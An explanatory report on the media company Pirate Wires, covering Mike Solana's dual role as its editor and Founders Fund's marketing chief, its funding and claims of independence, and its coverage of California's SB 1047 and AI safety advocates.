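# Pirate Wires and Founders Fund: ownership, funding and ties to Peter Thiel's circle

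## What is Pirate Wires, and what does Mike Solana do at Founders Fund?

Pirate Wires is an American media company that publishes news, essays and interviews about technology, politics and culture. Mike Solana started it as a newsletter in the summer of 2020 and is still its editor-in-chief. He already worked at Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture capital firm, and is now its chief marketing officer. Venture capital firms use investors' money to buy stakes in young companies and profit if those companies grow. Peter Thiel, who had earlier co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, started Founders Fund in 2005 with Ken Howery and Luke Nosek. By 2025 the firm managed about $17 billion, some of it in AI companies. Pirate Wires covers AI, proposals to regulate it and the people who make those proposals, so Solana's job at Founders Fund is relevant to how far readers can trust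 that coverage.

### From newsletter to company

Pirate Wires began as a sideline to Mike Solana's podcast, Problematic. Solana told the libertarian magazine Reason that he opened a page on Substack, a service for publishing and selling newsletters, to make money from the podcast (Suderman, *Mike Solana Wants You To Commit Thoughtcrimes*, 2022). He used the page to comment on the technology press, and was surprised when it drew much more attention than the podcast. He complained that people who hate the tech industry dominate coverage of it, and he wanted to be one of the voices on the other side.

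Accounts differ on when Pirate Wires began. In the letter that opened its website, Solana dates the start to the summer of 2020, when he was watching San Francisco from lockdown and disagreeing with nearly everything he read about it. He gives the same date in a later essay, *We Are the Media Now* (2024). Deep Tech Week's *Mike Solana*, a conference speaker biography, gives 2018 instead. Solana's date is almost certainly right, since he has given it twice and ties it to particular events, while the speaker biography gives only the year.

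Pirate Wires then grew in a fairly ordinary way for a successful newsletter. Solana hired writers and editors, added more newsletters and a podcast, and moved from Substack to a paywalled site of its own. Around the start of 2023 he raised outside money to expand. In a welcome note to subscribers, Solana lists the main lines of coverage: the Industry, on the technology business; the White Pill, on science and ambitious engineering; Dolores Park, on San Francisco politics; and the flagship letter, with features, guest posts and his own column. In June 2026 he was still conducting interviews himself, including the one with Semafor co-founder Ben Smith in *The Enduring Appeal of Good Journalism* (2026).

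### Solana's titles at the firm

Solana came to Founders Fund from book publishing, having edited non-fiction at Penguin, according to *Mike Solana*, an undated biography on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *Michael Solana*, a page on the French-language financial data site Zonebourse, dates his start at the firm to October 2011. It also lists him under "Private Equity Investor", but that looks like a database category. His other biographies describe him as working in marketing, content and events, never as choosing investments.

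Solana's earliest dated title at Founders Fund is vice president. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel’s VC Fund to Host Conference for Ideological ‘Heretics’* quoted him as a vice president when the firm announced its Hereticon conference in 2019. In the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, a speaker he invited that October also remembers him as a vice president. He still held the title when Suderman interviewed him in early 2022. The Foundation for American Innovation's biography adds that he focused on "community and brand". It probably dates from the same period, because it directs readers to Pirate Wires on Substack.

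He was chief marketing officer by 8 February 2024, when the investor Joe Lonsdale introduced him by that title on the podcast episode *Mike Solana on Exposing Government Corruption, Saving San Francisco* (2024). The promotion, if it was one, came between the spring of 2022 and that date. Newcomer's *Silicon Valley’s Media War* (2025) used the title in October 2025, and Founders Fund listed it on its staff page in August 2026. No report of a change in either of his jobs had appeared by early December 2026.

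Two sources do not fit this sequence. The easier one to explain is *'The Thought of American Greatness'*, a 2025 interview in The American Conservative. Its introduction lists Solana as vice president of Founders Fund and owner of "Pirate Wares". Given the mistake in the outlet's name, the editor may well have been working from an old biography.

The other is harder to dismiss. Zonebourse's undated profile lists Solana as an "Entrepreneur-in-Residence" at Founders Fund, a title venture firms usually give to someone who is building a company at the firm or looking for one to build. The rest of the profile matches the firm's current biography of him almost word for word, except that he "previously ran" the firm's creative programming, where the current version has "runs". Zonebourse probably copied an earlier version of the firm's page. If so, Solana may have stepped back from the firm's events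 for a time to build Pirate Wires, perhaps after he raised money in 2023, and then returned as marketing chief. This is a guess based on the wording and the gap between his two dated titles, and no dated statement by Solana or the firm confirms it. It matters somewhat for the outlet's history because it would mean that Founders Fund kept its editor on in a post meant for company builders while he was turning a newsletter into a business. Whether the post came with a salary is unknown.

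### What the job involves

In 2022, Suderman described the work as running the firm's branding to attract young investors and companies. Branding matters in venture capital because the founders of a promising start-up can often choose among several firms offering money on similar terms, so a firm's reputation with founders affects which deals it gets to make. Solana's job is to maintain a reputation for treating founders well. The Generalist, a business newsletter, recounts that Founders Fund launched with a promise never to remove entrepreneurs from their own companies, which directly challenged how established firms behaved.

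Solana's work at Founders Fund is largely in media and events. The firm credits him with running its podcast, Anatomy of Next; its annual summit, Symposium (also known as F50); and Hereticon. The Foundation for American Innovation's older biography also lists a professional networking series, Shop Talk, and the firm's content in general among his responsibilities. He also contributed to *Zero to One*, Thiel's 2014 book on start-ups, according to the notes for an interview on the podcast Pod of Jake.

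Solana is a fairly senior employee of Founders Fund but not a partner. The firm's staff page lists eleven partners, including Thiel, and places Solana further down with the chief financial officer and the general counsel. A different person, Erin Gleason, is chief communications officer, the title that usually covers dealings with the press. Partners in a venture firm normally receive a share of the profits from successful investments, while other staff may receive only a salary, or a salary and a smaller share. Solana's published biographies don't give his pay or say whether he has any share in the firm's profits. He has a clear interest in keeping his job, but outsiders don't know how large a financial interest he has in any particular company the firm has invested in.

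Founders Fund and Solana are both open about the connection. The firm names Pirate Wires in the second sentence of his biography, before his duties there, and he discusses both jobs in interviews. But his welcome note to Pirate Wires subscribers gives his title as editor-in-chief and doesn't mention Founders Fund. The link is easy to find, but readers who don't look him up may never learn of it. Disclosure in journalism means telling readers about an interest within the article it affects, which a biography on another company's website doesn't do.

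### Hereticon

The conference is where Solana's work for Founders Fund comes closest to his work as a writer. The firm billed it as "a conference for thoughtcrime", for people whose opinions would get them into trouble elsewhere. It was first planned for May 2020 in New Orleans, with sessions on biological self-modification, the abolition of college, constitutional monarchy and UFOs, and possibly a séance. Gizmodo mocked the programme and, in the same article, disclosed its own history with Thiel, who had secretly financed the lawsuit that bankrupted its former parent company, Gawker Media.

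The pandemic delayed the event until January 2022, when it took place in Miami Beach. Solana told Suderman that critics had treated it as a sort of Nazi conference, although he had announced nothing about race or "pure politics". He said he had wanted people to voice forbidden ideas there, not merely complain about censorship.

Solana chose the end of the world as the theme of the second Hereticon, held in Miami Beach from 28 to 31 October 2024. In the invitation he signed on the Founders Fund website, he argues against two groups. The first is "celebrity safetyists", who he says want to stop work in every field from synthetic biology to advanced computing until the risk is near zero. The second is techno-optimists who believe that technology has only ever done good. He writes that the danger of catastrophe is real, and he counts the unknowable effects of general artificial intelligence among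 its sources. But he argues that such danger comes with living in a time of great progress, and so "yes, we are at risk of the apocalypse, and that is good." He especially invites the most dedicated "doomers", a disparaging name for people who think AI may destroy humanity, to come and argue with the other camp.

So the firm's marketing chief, writing for the firm, did not deny that AI could be catastrophic. But he caricatured the people most worried about it as wanting to halt whole sciences, when many AI safety advocates ask for something much narrower. Solana wrote the invitation in the style of Pirate Wires and signed it with his surname, as he does in the outlet's welcome note. Founders Fund employs him for a public voice that he also sells to subscribers. The two uses are hard to separate, and a reader of both could reasonably take them for parts of a single project, although nothing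 public shows that the firm regards the outlet that way.

### Ties to Thiel and the people around him

Solana's link to Thiel predates his job at Founders Fund. In the introduction to the interview *More American Than America* (Pirate Wires, 2025), Solana recalls reading an essay by Thiel about the Seasteading Institute, a group that hoped to found small new nations on the ocean, outside the law of any existing country. He wrote to the institute's founder, Patri Friedman, and offered to work for free. Friedman accepted, and Solana met Thiel at one of the group's meet-ups in 2009. Suderman gives a shorter account, in which a brief attachment to anarcho-capitalism (the belief that markets could replace the state) led Solana to Thiel. The two accounts are consistent, but both evidently rely on Solana's own memory.

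Solana has worked for Thiel since 2011. Asked about his newsletter in 2022, he said the real reason he did it was probably "because I'm allowed to do it", which he attributed to working for Thiel, who "allows people to do weird shit". Solana clearly meant this as evidence of his freedom, but it also implies that Thiel could withdraw his permission. Nothing on record shows Thiel doing so or threatening to. Solana made the remark before Pirate Wires took outside financing, when it was much smaller.

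Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, ranks above Solana at the firm. He is also the co-founder and chairman of Anduril, which makes military technology. Lazarus's *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout* (Fortune, 2026) identifies him as a fund director alongside Thiel. Stephens has called Pirate Wires techno-optimistic and compared reading it to being inside Solana's brain. Solana does not accept the label. In *We Are the Media Now*, he writes that he values technology and business as such but criticises particular technologies and companies all the time.

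The second kind of tie is investment. Founders Fund put $1 billion into Anduril in 2025, its largest investment up to then. Solana's list of people Pirate Wires has interviewed includes Palmer Luckey, another of Anduril's founders, and Thiel. Solana therefore edits an outlet that has interviewed both his boss and a founder of a company his employer invests in. Both are conflicts of interest in the ordinary sense, because money or a job could bias someone's judgment, whether or not it does. That doesn't mean the interviews are soft, which one could judge only by reading them. Solana's access also extends well beyond his employer's friends. The same list includes Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and elsewhere in the essay Solana mentions interviews with the musician Grimes and Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey.

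The remaining ties are acquaintance. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel, which puts him in Thiel's circle. As far as the podcast shows, his connection with Solana is a friendly conversation and some warm promotion. The episode notes call Solana a "must-follow" and Pirate Wires one of the most influential new media companies. This is evidence of a shared outlook and mutual usefulness, but not that money changed hands or that anyone gave instructions. A guest appearance should count for far less than a salary in judging who might influence the outlet.

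Sixteen years after taking Solana on as an unpaid helper, Friedman joined him and the journalist Kelsey Piper for an interview about what had become of seasteading. Solana opened the published transcript by explaining how he had come to know both Friedman and Thiel. In his letter on leaving Substack, he also disclosed that he had a stake in the company, the only personal investment the letter mentions.

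## Who pays for Pirate Wires, and in what sense is it independent?

Pirate Wires has taken money from investors, subscribers and advertisers. As a private company, it doesn't make its accounts public, so outsiders can estimate its income only roughly. Solana maintains that it is fully independent. That is hard to assess without specifying what it is independent of, since an outlet can be free of Facebook's algorithm and still need the goodwill of a few investors.

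### The 2023 financing round

Around 4 July 2024, Solana wrote in *We Are the Media Now* that he had "raised a round of financing" 18 months earlier, which puts the round at about January 2023. He said he had wanted to build something bigger than himself, but he didn't name the investors, the amount or the share of the company they received.

Investors in a financing round buy shares in a company, or contracts that convert into shares later. Their rights vary widely. A large shareholder may get a board seat and a veto over a sale of the company, while the holder of a small convertible contract usually has no vote. American private companies don't have to publish a list of their shareholders, and the shareholdings in Pirate Wires are not public.

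Some later accounts state flatly that Founders Fund and Thiel funded the newsletter. They don't give an amount or a date, or explain whether "funded" means the firm bought shares or only paid Solana a salary while he wrote. When Christopher Beam raised the influence of Silicon Valley money in his October 2024 profile of Solana for The Atlantic, Solana answered that Pirate Wires is fully independent. His answer doesn't settle whether Founders Fund holds a stake.

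Founders Fund could plausibly have invested in Pirate Wires, because venture firms often get an early chance to invest in what their entrepreneurs-in-residence build. Zonebourse gives Solana that title, evidently not by mistake, since Pomp, who writes a daily letter for investors, also used it in the notes to an undated podcast interview. But in those notes Pomp also calls Pirate Wires "an independent media company" and doesn't mention any investment. Until Solana or an investor publishes the terms, a Founders Fund stake is only a reasonable guess.

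### Subscriptions and advertising

In 2024 a subscription to Pirate Wires cost $20 a month or $120 a year. Accounts usually put the readership at more than 100,000 subscribers, and some describe them all as paying. If all of them paid, Pirate Wires would take in about $12 million a year at the annual price, or about $24 million at the monthly price.

The figure almost certainly includes people who pay nothing. When Pirate Wires launched its website, Solana addressed free and paid subscribers separately and told the free ones they would keep receiving the newsletters they had chosen. The company was still recruiting free readers in about June 2024, when it used the notes to *Alito's False Flag, Vivek's Buzzfeed Makeover, Infrastructure Bill Fail* to invite podcast listeners to sign up at no cost.

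The Free Press, the opinion and news outlet that Bari Weiss founded on Substack, charges similar prices and gives some idea of Pirate Wires' likely scale. According to Sacra's *The Free Press's contrarian subscription model*, it has more than 170,000 paying subscribers, and 11.3% of the people on its list pay, which implies a list of about 1.5 million. If Pirate Wires had 100,000 paying readers, it would have more than half as many as the publisher that Sacra ranks first on Substack by revenue. In July 2024, however, Solana called the company "technically succeeding" and asked readers to buy gift subscriptions, which does not suggest a business of that size.

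If 100,000 is the whole list and Pirate Wires converts readers into paying subscribers at the same rate as The Free Press, about 11,300 people pay, bringing in about $1.4 million a year at the annual price. Sacra considers that conversion rate unusually high. At 5%, the income would be $600,000 a year. Discounts, gifts and company accounts could raise or lower these estimates, but Pirate Wires appears to be a small business, so a single large advertiser or a few corporate accounts would matter a good deal.

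Pirate Wires sells advertising, and disclosed in December 2024 that the prediction market Polymarket was one of its advertisers. In the launch note, Solana blamed the pursuit of "cheap advertising revenue" for much of what is wrong with the press, but he was objecting to writing designed to go viral. His 2024 essay lists advertising among the things any news company needs, along with paying readers and control of its own distribution. Companies that want to reach founders and investors will pay to advertise to a small audience of them, so Pirate Wires can sell advertising without chasing traffic. But the companies most interested in that audience are often ones the outlet covers.

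Less is known about other income. The essay promotes a feature that reads articles aloud in a clone of Solana's voice, made with software from the AI company ElevenLabs. Solana calls this an "integration" and doesn't say whether Pirate Wires buys the service, gets it free or earns money from it. He mentions no income from events. Hereticon belongs to Founders Fund, so its ticket sales and costs can't be used to judge the outlet's finances.

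### Solana's case for independence

Solana bases his case for the paywall on the history of online publishing. Newspapers used to control their own delivery and depend on advertising. BuzzFeed, Vice and similar start-ups also sold advertising but relied on Facebook and other platforms for readers. Facebook then began charging for traffic it had given away, and publishers without a base of email subscribers had few other ways to reach readers. The New York Times, by contrast, had put up a paywall in 2011 and offered many newsletters by 2014. He concludes that a publisher should own its list of readers' email addresses and charge those readers directly, which Substack had made possible even for a writer working alone.

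Solana also thinks that how a publication is funded changes its writing. In his welcome note to subscribers, he argues that articles written to catch attention on social media end up in "a single voice". He made a similar argument to Lonsdale in February 2024, when he recommended subscriptions as the way to build an outlet that doesn't depend on clickbait.

This argument is persuasive about platforms, and the collapse of the publishers he names supports it, but it is weaker about independence in general. Readers can cancel, so an outlet that depends on subscriptions has a reason to avoid annoying its subscribers. Solana describes the people who share his perspective as a "large, growing, and completely marginalized tech demographic". If they make up most of the paying audience, Pirate Wires would have a commercial reason to defend the technology industry even without pressure from investors.

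Solana also defends open bias. He mocks the politician and businessman Vivek Ramaswamy, who had bought a stake in BuzzFeed and advised it to welcome every political opinion. Solana replies that an outlet that stands for everything has no identity, and that "nobody subscribes, for money, to nothing". In his experience, "the more we share our biases, the more our readers trust us".

Solana is partly right. Readers can allow for a bias they know about, and newspapers that claim to have none are often unconvincing. But he is talking about opinions, not financial interests. A reader who knows that he likes technology companies still doesn't know which of them his employer has invested in, or who bought shares in Pirate Wires.

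To show that he criticises technology companies too, he cites the outlet's attacks on Apple for yielding to activist employees and on Google for what he considers racism in its Gemini AI model. He adds that Pirate Wires has written about Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Microsoft. Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024) quotes a less friendly survey of the outlet's targets, from Zoë Bernard's Business Insider report on pro-technology media. Bernard lists articles against the public health official Anthony Fauci, diversity activists at Google, Disney, the head of the broadcaster NPR and, above all, San Francisco's liberal politicians.

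The two lists are fairly consistent. Solana does criticize technology companies, but in the cases he describes most fully, Apple and Google, he complains that the company gave in to the cultural left. Many technology investors would agree, and an investor in start-ups loses little when a newsletter attacks Apple or Google, so these articles are only weak evidence of independence from venture capital. A critical investigation of a company in which his employer or one of his own backers had a large stake would be much stronger evidence.

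### The appeal to rich readers

Later in the same essay, Solana asks wealthy people in technology for help. He wants them to subscribe, give 20 more subscriptions to friends, which would cost $2,400 at the annual price, and recommend Pirate Wires to their followers. He asks anyone running a famous technology company to contact him about a subscription for the whole team. Most importantly, he writes, they should "give us information." He tells them that they feed a hostile outlet when they bring it a scoop and starve a "value-aligned company" when they withhold one.

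The request for scoops probably matters more than the request for money. All reporters worry about losing a good source, but Solana is asking the people he covers to choose between outlets according to which side each is on, and he presents his own as the team that doesn't want them "liquidated". He promises to defend them against unfair attacks whether they help or not, though he says he'll find it annoying, and he doesn't offer favourable coverage in exchange for scoops. Even so, an outlet that gets its exclusives this way has a strong reason not to offend the people who supply them.

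In 2025 the journalist Radley Balko called Pirate Wires a "rich-people-backed platform". He was not a neutral judge, since he was responding to an article it had published about him. The phrase is probably accurate, but it would fit nearly any start-up that had raised money privately, because American securities rules reserve most private offerings for investors with high incomes or more than $1 million in assets besides their home. Solana plainly thought in 2024 that the rich were not backing him enough, as he complained that every billionaire in technology was either cheering from afar or trying to build a rival.

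Solana considers Chris Hughes's purchase of The New Republic, Marc Benioff's of Time and Jeff Bezos's of The Washington Post "all complete disasters". He thinks these owners were too anxious to avoid trouble and too respectful of newsrooms that disliked technology and business, whereas critics of such purchases usually fear that the owner will interfere. He would rather start a new outlet with people who agree with him. So when he calls Pirate Wires independent, he seems to mean independent of social media platforms and the established press. The traditional barrier between a newspaper's owners and its reporters has little part in his account.

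### Ownership, income, editing and the second job

It helps to take four kinds of independence separately, because the evidence on them differs.

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Pirate Wires*, an entry on a website that rates news outlets, states that Solana owns the company, and The American Conservative also introduced him as its owner. Neither says how the shares are divided. He sold some form of stake in 2023, so "owner" most likely means that he holds the controlling share. Founders usually keep a majority after a first funding round, and nothing public suggests that he didn't. But a minority investor can still have contractual rights over a company, and it is unknown whether any investor has them here.

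Pirate Wires doesn't visibly depend on any one payer for its income, although a large advertiser or corporate subscriber would be hard to see from outside. It does depend on the technology industry as a whole, which supplies much of its intended audience and at least some of its advertising. Losing goodwill across the industry would hurt it far more than it would hurt a newspaper with a wide readership.

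No public evidence shows that an investor, an advertiser or Founders Fund has ever ordered, stopped or changed an article. Solana says he publishes what he would like to read. His public opinions suggest that he doesn't clear them with anyone. RealClearBooks' *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), an excerpt from Beam's profile, lists many of them, including that Donald Trump is "the greatest clown in human history", that J. D. Vance would be good in the White House, that fewer people should vote, and that the Capitol rioters should have been shot, an opinion he later retracted.

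An editor can ordinarily refuse an owner's request, but at Pirate Wires the editor and the main owner appear to be the same man, who also works for Founders Fund. If he wanted to spare a company criticism for business reasons, only his writers could object, and Pirate Wires has published little about how free they are to do so.

Solana regards his second job, at Founders Fund, as a source of freedom. He told The American Conservative that when speaking out was risky, around 2019, he "was protected from the worst of it" because the firm valued independent thinking far more than good press. He felt this gave him a duty to speak. He has a point, because a writer with another salary can risk losing subscribers and advertisers. But the job protects him only from outsiders, as his remark to Suderman about Thiel's permission implied, and he would have most to lose by publishing something that seriously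 damaged Founders Fund. The missing list of investors matters because the firm, if it also owns part of Pirate Wires, could put pressure on him as both his employer and a shareholder.

### Outlets that technology investors own outright

Some technology investors have become publishers themselves. The large venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) produces its own shows and articles. In *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media*, an episode of one of those shows, Srinivasan and Torenberg (2025) discuss why "going direct", meaning that technology companies address the public without journalists, is "no longer optional". Their account is close to Solana's. They say that the press's old business model collapsed, and that clickbait and hostile coverage of technology followed.

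Pirate Wires is more independent than Andreessen Horowitz's own shows in a few practical ways. The firm can treat a show as marketing and run it at a loss, whereas Pirate Wires has to publish things that people will pay for. As far as anyone knows, its editor can also criticise a company in his employer's portfolio without asking a colleague to approve the script. But the firm's shows are more open about their funding, since anyone watching on the a16z website can see who pays for them, while readers of Pirate Wires can't find out who its investors are.

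Full ownership also brings the power to choose the editor. David Ellison, the chief executive of Paramount Skydance and son of Oracle's founder, made Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. The network then faced several allegations of editorial interference, according to an article from PIJI, an Australian organisation that promotes public interest journalism. In the same article, the journalist Gil Duran warns that technology elites and venture capitalists are beginning to "eat media alive". Pirate Wires doesn't fit that description well, because Solana founded it and nobody bought it from him. If he does hold the controlling share, no investor can replace him as editor unless the 2023 agreement gave them that right.

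## What has Pirate Wires published about AI regulation and AI safety advocates?

Pirate Wires published its most detailed work on AI policy in the summer of 2024, when California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties and legal liability on developers of the largest AI models. It ran an explainer by Sanjana Friedman on 17 July, an article about one of the bill's main backers on 19 July, and a long guest essay against the bill in August. Its later AI coverage is more scattered. The writers include Solana, staff reporters and outside contributors, and they don't all make the same criticism of people who worry about AI.

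### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

AI researcher Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that believes AI could cause human extinction. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for making AI models safer and more secure and launched publicly on 16 July 2024. Three days later, Gorrell (2024) argued in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* that Hendrycks could profit from a market the bill would create. One copy of the article is dated 19 June, which must be a mistake because the article describes events in July.

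Gorrell first ties Hendrycks to the bill. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May that Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, approached his group and the other co-sponsors for help with the details. Hendrycks posted a long defence of the provisions soon after the bill appeared, and testified for it before a legislative committee on 2 July. Gorrell concludes that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name", but also quotes Calvin describing a smaller role, in which the group gave technical advice and Wiener and his staff made the final decision on everything that went in.

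SB 1047 required developers of large models to get outside audits. Gorrell also thought Gray Swan could sell those developers tools to prepare for the audits, particularly Shade, which could collect the safety data an auditor would check.

Other people had already raised the matter, and Hendrycks had answered them on X two days before the article came out. He said the bill's audits were like an accounting firm's, checking whether a company did what it said it did, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he had no part in any such work. Gorrell called these replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He argued that an accounting firm would still need data from somewhere, and that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser when the company's website listed him as co-founder and chief strategy adviser.

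Pirate Wires later added two notes to the article. One clarified the order in which Wiener had contacted CAIS and its lobbying arm. The other, more important note corrected the claim that a new state agency would be able to designate the auditors. That power could have greatly benefited a company with friends at the agency, but without it Gray Swan would have had to compete for customers.

Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become an auditing company, and had a business model that didn't depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) later reported both the criticism and the divestment.

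Gorrell was right to report this. Hendrycks owned part of a company whose market the bill might have enlarged, which is a conflict of interest. Gray Swan's denial doesn't fully answer the point about data, since a developer could buy a testing tool to meet a legal duty even if the tool was designed for another purpose. But there is very little evidence that money shaped the bill. Gorrell mostly writes that Hendrycks "could" benefit, though his headline states the conflict as fact. He also reports that Gray Swan had won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government, and suggests this put it in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in Britain, but he gives no evidence that it meant to. If anything, the contract suggests that the company could find customers without a law like SB 1047.

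The two sides drew opposite lessons from the divestment. Dean Ball, who wrote the guest essay in August, noted that the divestment came after Pirate Wires covered the story and thought it showed how easily such conflicts arise. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, blames "trolls" for inventing the conflict, puts the equity that Hendrycks gave away at about $20 million, and treats the episode as the source of his reputation for being incorruptible. Both can be partly right, because Hendrycks could have had a real conflict and then given up the equity to end it.

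### Dean Ball's essay

In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (21 August 2024), Ball, a writer on AI policy, tried to explain why Wiener, an ambitious San Francisco politician, would defend a bill that much of the technology industry hated. He argues that effective altruists had won Wiener over. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and it funds much of the work on AI safety.

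SB 1047 would have made developers liable for major crimes that other people committed with their models. Developers lose control of an open-source model once they release it, because anyone can download and modify it. Liability therefore makes releasing a model this way riskier than keeping it on the company's own servers, and Ball predicts "the gradual death of frontier open-source AI". He thinks this would suit the bill's backers, since many effective altruists regard open-source AI as a threat to everyone alive, and CAIS had earlier proposed strict rules for far smaller models.

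Ball argues that when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, almost all the groups working on AI policy drew their people and money from EA, so legislators who wanted advice got it from them. In Washington, legislators soon heard from other experts too. The Senate held a series of forums with more than 150 people from universities, companies, unions and civil rights groups, and its working group then advised against rushing into heavy regulation. California had no such process, according to Ball. Wiener turned for advice to Hendrycks and CAIS, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, then the largest EA funder.

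Ball also traces a longer connection between Wiener and EA through housing. Wiener has championed laws to allow more home building since at least 2018, and Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the movement for such laws. By the time the nonprofit California YIMBY sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills in 2021, Open Philanthropy had given the movement about $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY. Ball is therefore not surprised that Wiener shares EA's position on AI.

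Finally, Ball points to Wiener's own ambition. Ball thinks California legislators see themselves as the only responsible regulators of technology in America and, like the European Union, want to write rules that companies will have to follow everywhere. In his account, Wiener already wanted to write such rules, and the safety advocates gave him a reason to do it.

The housing argument is the weakest part of the essay. The money went to a housing group, for a cause Wiener already supported, and nothing in Ball's account connects it to AI. The claim about access is stronger, and Alexander partly confirms it. He says an ex-girlfriend of his once explained AI risk to a state senator and later heard that the senator had taken it to heart. He also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. So people who worried about AI did reach Wiener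 early and informally. That explains how he came to the subject, but he may still have accepted their argument because he found it convincing.

Ball's description of a closed circle also fits poorly with the bill's history. He concedes that the bill went through many revisions in six months. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was hesitant about an earlier version and viewed the bill more favorably after the drafters adopted its suggestions. Ball could fairly object that Anthropic also has EA roots, but the bill would have regulated the company.

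### Supporters and opponents of SB 1047

Ball's boldest claim comes early, that "almost all other relevant parties outside the Effective Altruism community" had opposed the bill for months. His strong list of opponents includes hundreds of academic researchers, including the prominent AI scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, as well as venture capitalists, most start-up founders who had spoken up, large technology companies, and the congressional Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna.

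The list of supporters is also long, and much of it lies outside EA.

| | Supported SB 1047 | Opposed SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic (after amendments), xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Co-sponsors and organised groups | CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | AI trade groups |
| Scientists | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun |
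| Investors and politicians | Elon Musk; majorities of 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate | Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway, Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna |

Some of this support, including Musk's, came after Ball's essay, so he couldn't have included it. But the bill had three co-sponsors from early on, and he names only CAIS. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth movement, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster for academics. Alexander, who counts himself among the AI safety camp, says Economic Security Project Action "isn't part of our conspiracy".

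Ball's claim is more defensible if "relevant parties" means the technology industry, but it is wrong as a description of California. After opponents published a poll with a heavily loaded question, the two sides argued about polling, and people from both then agreed on a neutral wording. When asked with that wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, and Alexander also reports strong support among Republicans and technology workers. Poll answers about an unfamiliar bill don't show deep conviction, but these hardly fit the story of a small sect against everyone else.

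The supporters also had an answer on open-source AI. Alexander imagines a terrorist group adapting a free Meta model to build a weapon. He writes that critics preferred to regulate the use of AI rather than the model, but terrorists won't obey Californian regulations. He concludes that a rule can only work on the company that made the model, because it is the last party in the chain that will follow the law. Ball thinks it is unjust and damaging to hold developers responsible for people they can't control. He and Alexander disagree about how dangerous the models are likely to become, and Wiener's friendships and Hendrycks's shares are irrelevant to that question.

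Alexander also directs the charge of self-interest at an opponent of the bill. He quotes a passage pointing out that Li, whose article against the bill Pelosi had cited, had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that campaigned hardest against SB 1047. Ball's essay discusses Hendrycks's start-up but presents Li only as a senior academic. It also cites the objections of venture capitalists without mentioning that the editor of Pirate Wires works for a venture capital firm.

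Pirate Wires avoided the worst claims about SB 1047. According to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, some venture capital firms spread rumours that the bill would send start-up founders to jail, but neither Gorrell nor Ball repeats this. Ball was also willing to argue with the other side, and went through the amended bill with Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*.

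### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Alexander found this absurd, because opponents had spent months demanding that the bill leave small developers alone. He suspected that Newsom was returning favors from wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, though he admitted he didn't fully understand why Conway cared.

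In his essay for Pirate Wires, Ball called the AI safety movement "doomerism" and quoted with approval an OpenAI employee's description of it as "structurally power-seeking". After the veto of SB 1047, he called the movement "a long-term friend of anyone who wants to see positive technological transformation" and proposed splitting the bill into smaller measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. He said he had held this view all along, but his writing for Pirate Wires did not suggest it.

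After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on the most advanced models. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that includes transparency rules and whistleblower protections, two of the measures Ball had suggested. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener described the bill as writing into law safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

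### AI in the 2025 coverage

By 2025 Pirate Wires was arguing with a different set of AI critics. At the end of that year it published a list of Solana's 24 favourite articles, several of them about AI. Staff members Blake Dodge and Harris Sockel used town records and another writer's research to argue that data centres use far less water than people think, only a few per cent of what golf courses or farming use. Riley Nork opposed a ban on Waymo's driverless cars after one killed a popular cat in San Francisco. In *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis Isn’t Real*, Dodge disputed reports that chatbots were driving healthy people mad. According to Solana's summary, many of those people were already ill.

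These disputes are about water, traffic and mental health, and have little to do with whether advanced AI could escape human control. The selection contains nothing on SB 53, proposals for Congress to override state AI laws, or the political committees that AI investors and companies fund to influence elections. But the selection is a list of an editor's favourites, so it is poor evidence of what Pirate Wires ignored.

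Some articles were less friendly to the industry. Dodge went to the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and politicians, and gently criticised the argument made there that America must sell off its national forests to power data centres and beat China. Solana's *Slop World* complained that bots, paid influence and AI-generated material were taking over the internet. In both that article and his attack on Google's Gemini, Solana objects to AI's effect on culture but doesn't ask for regulation.

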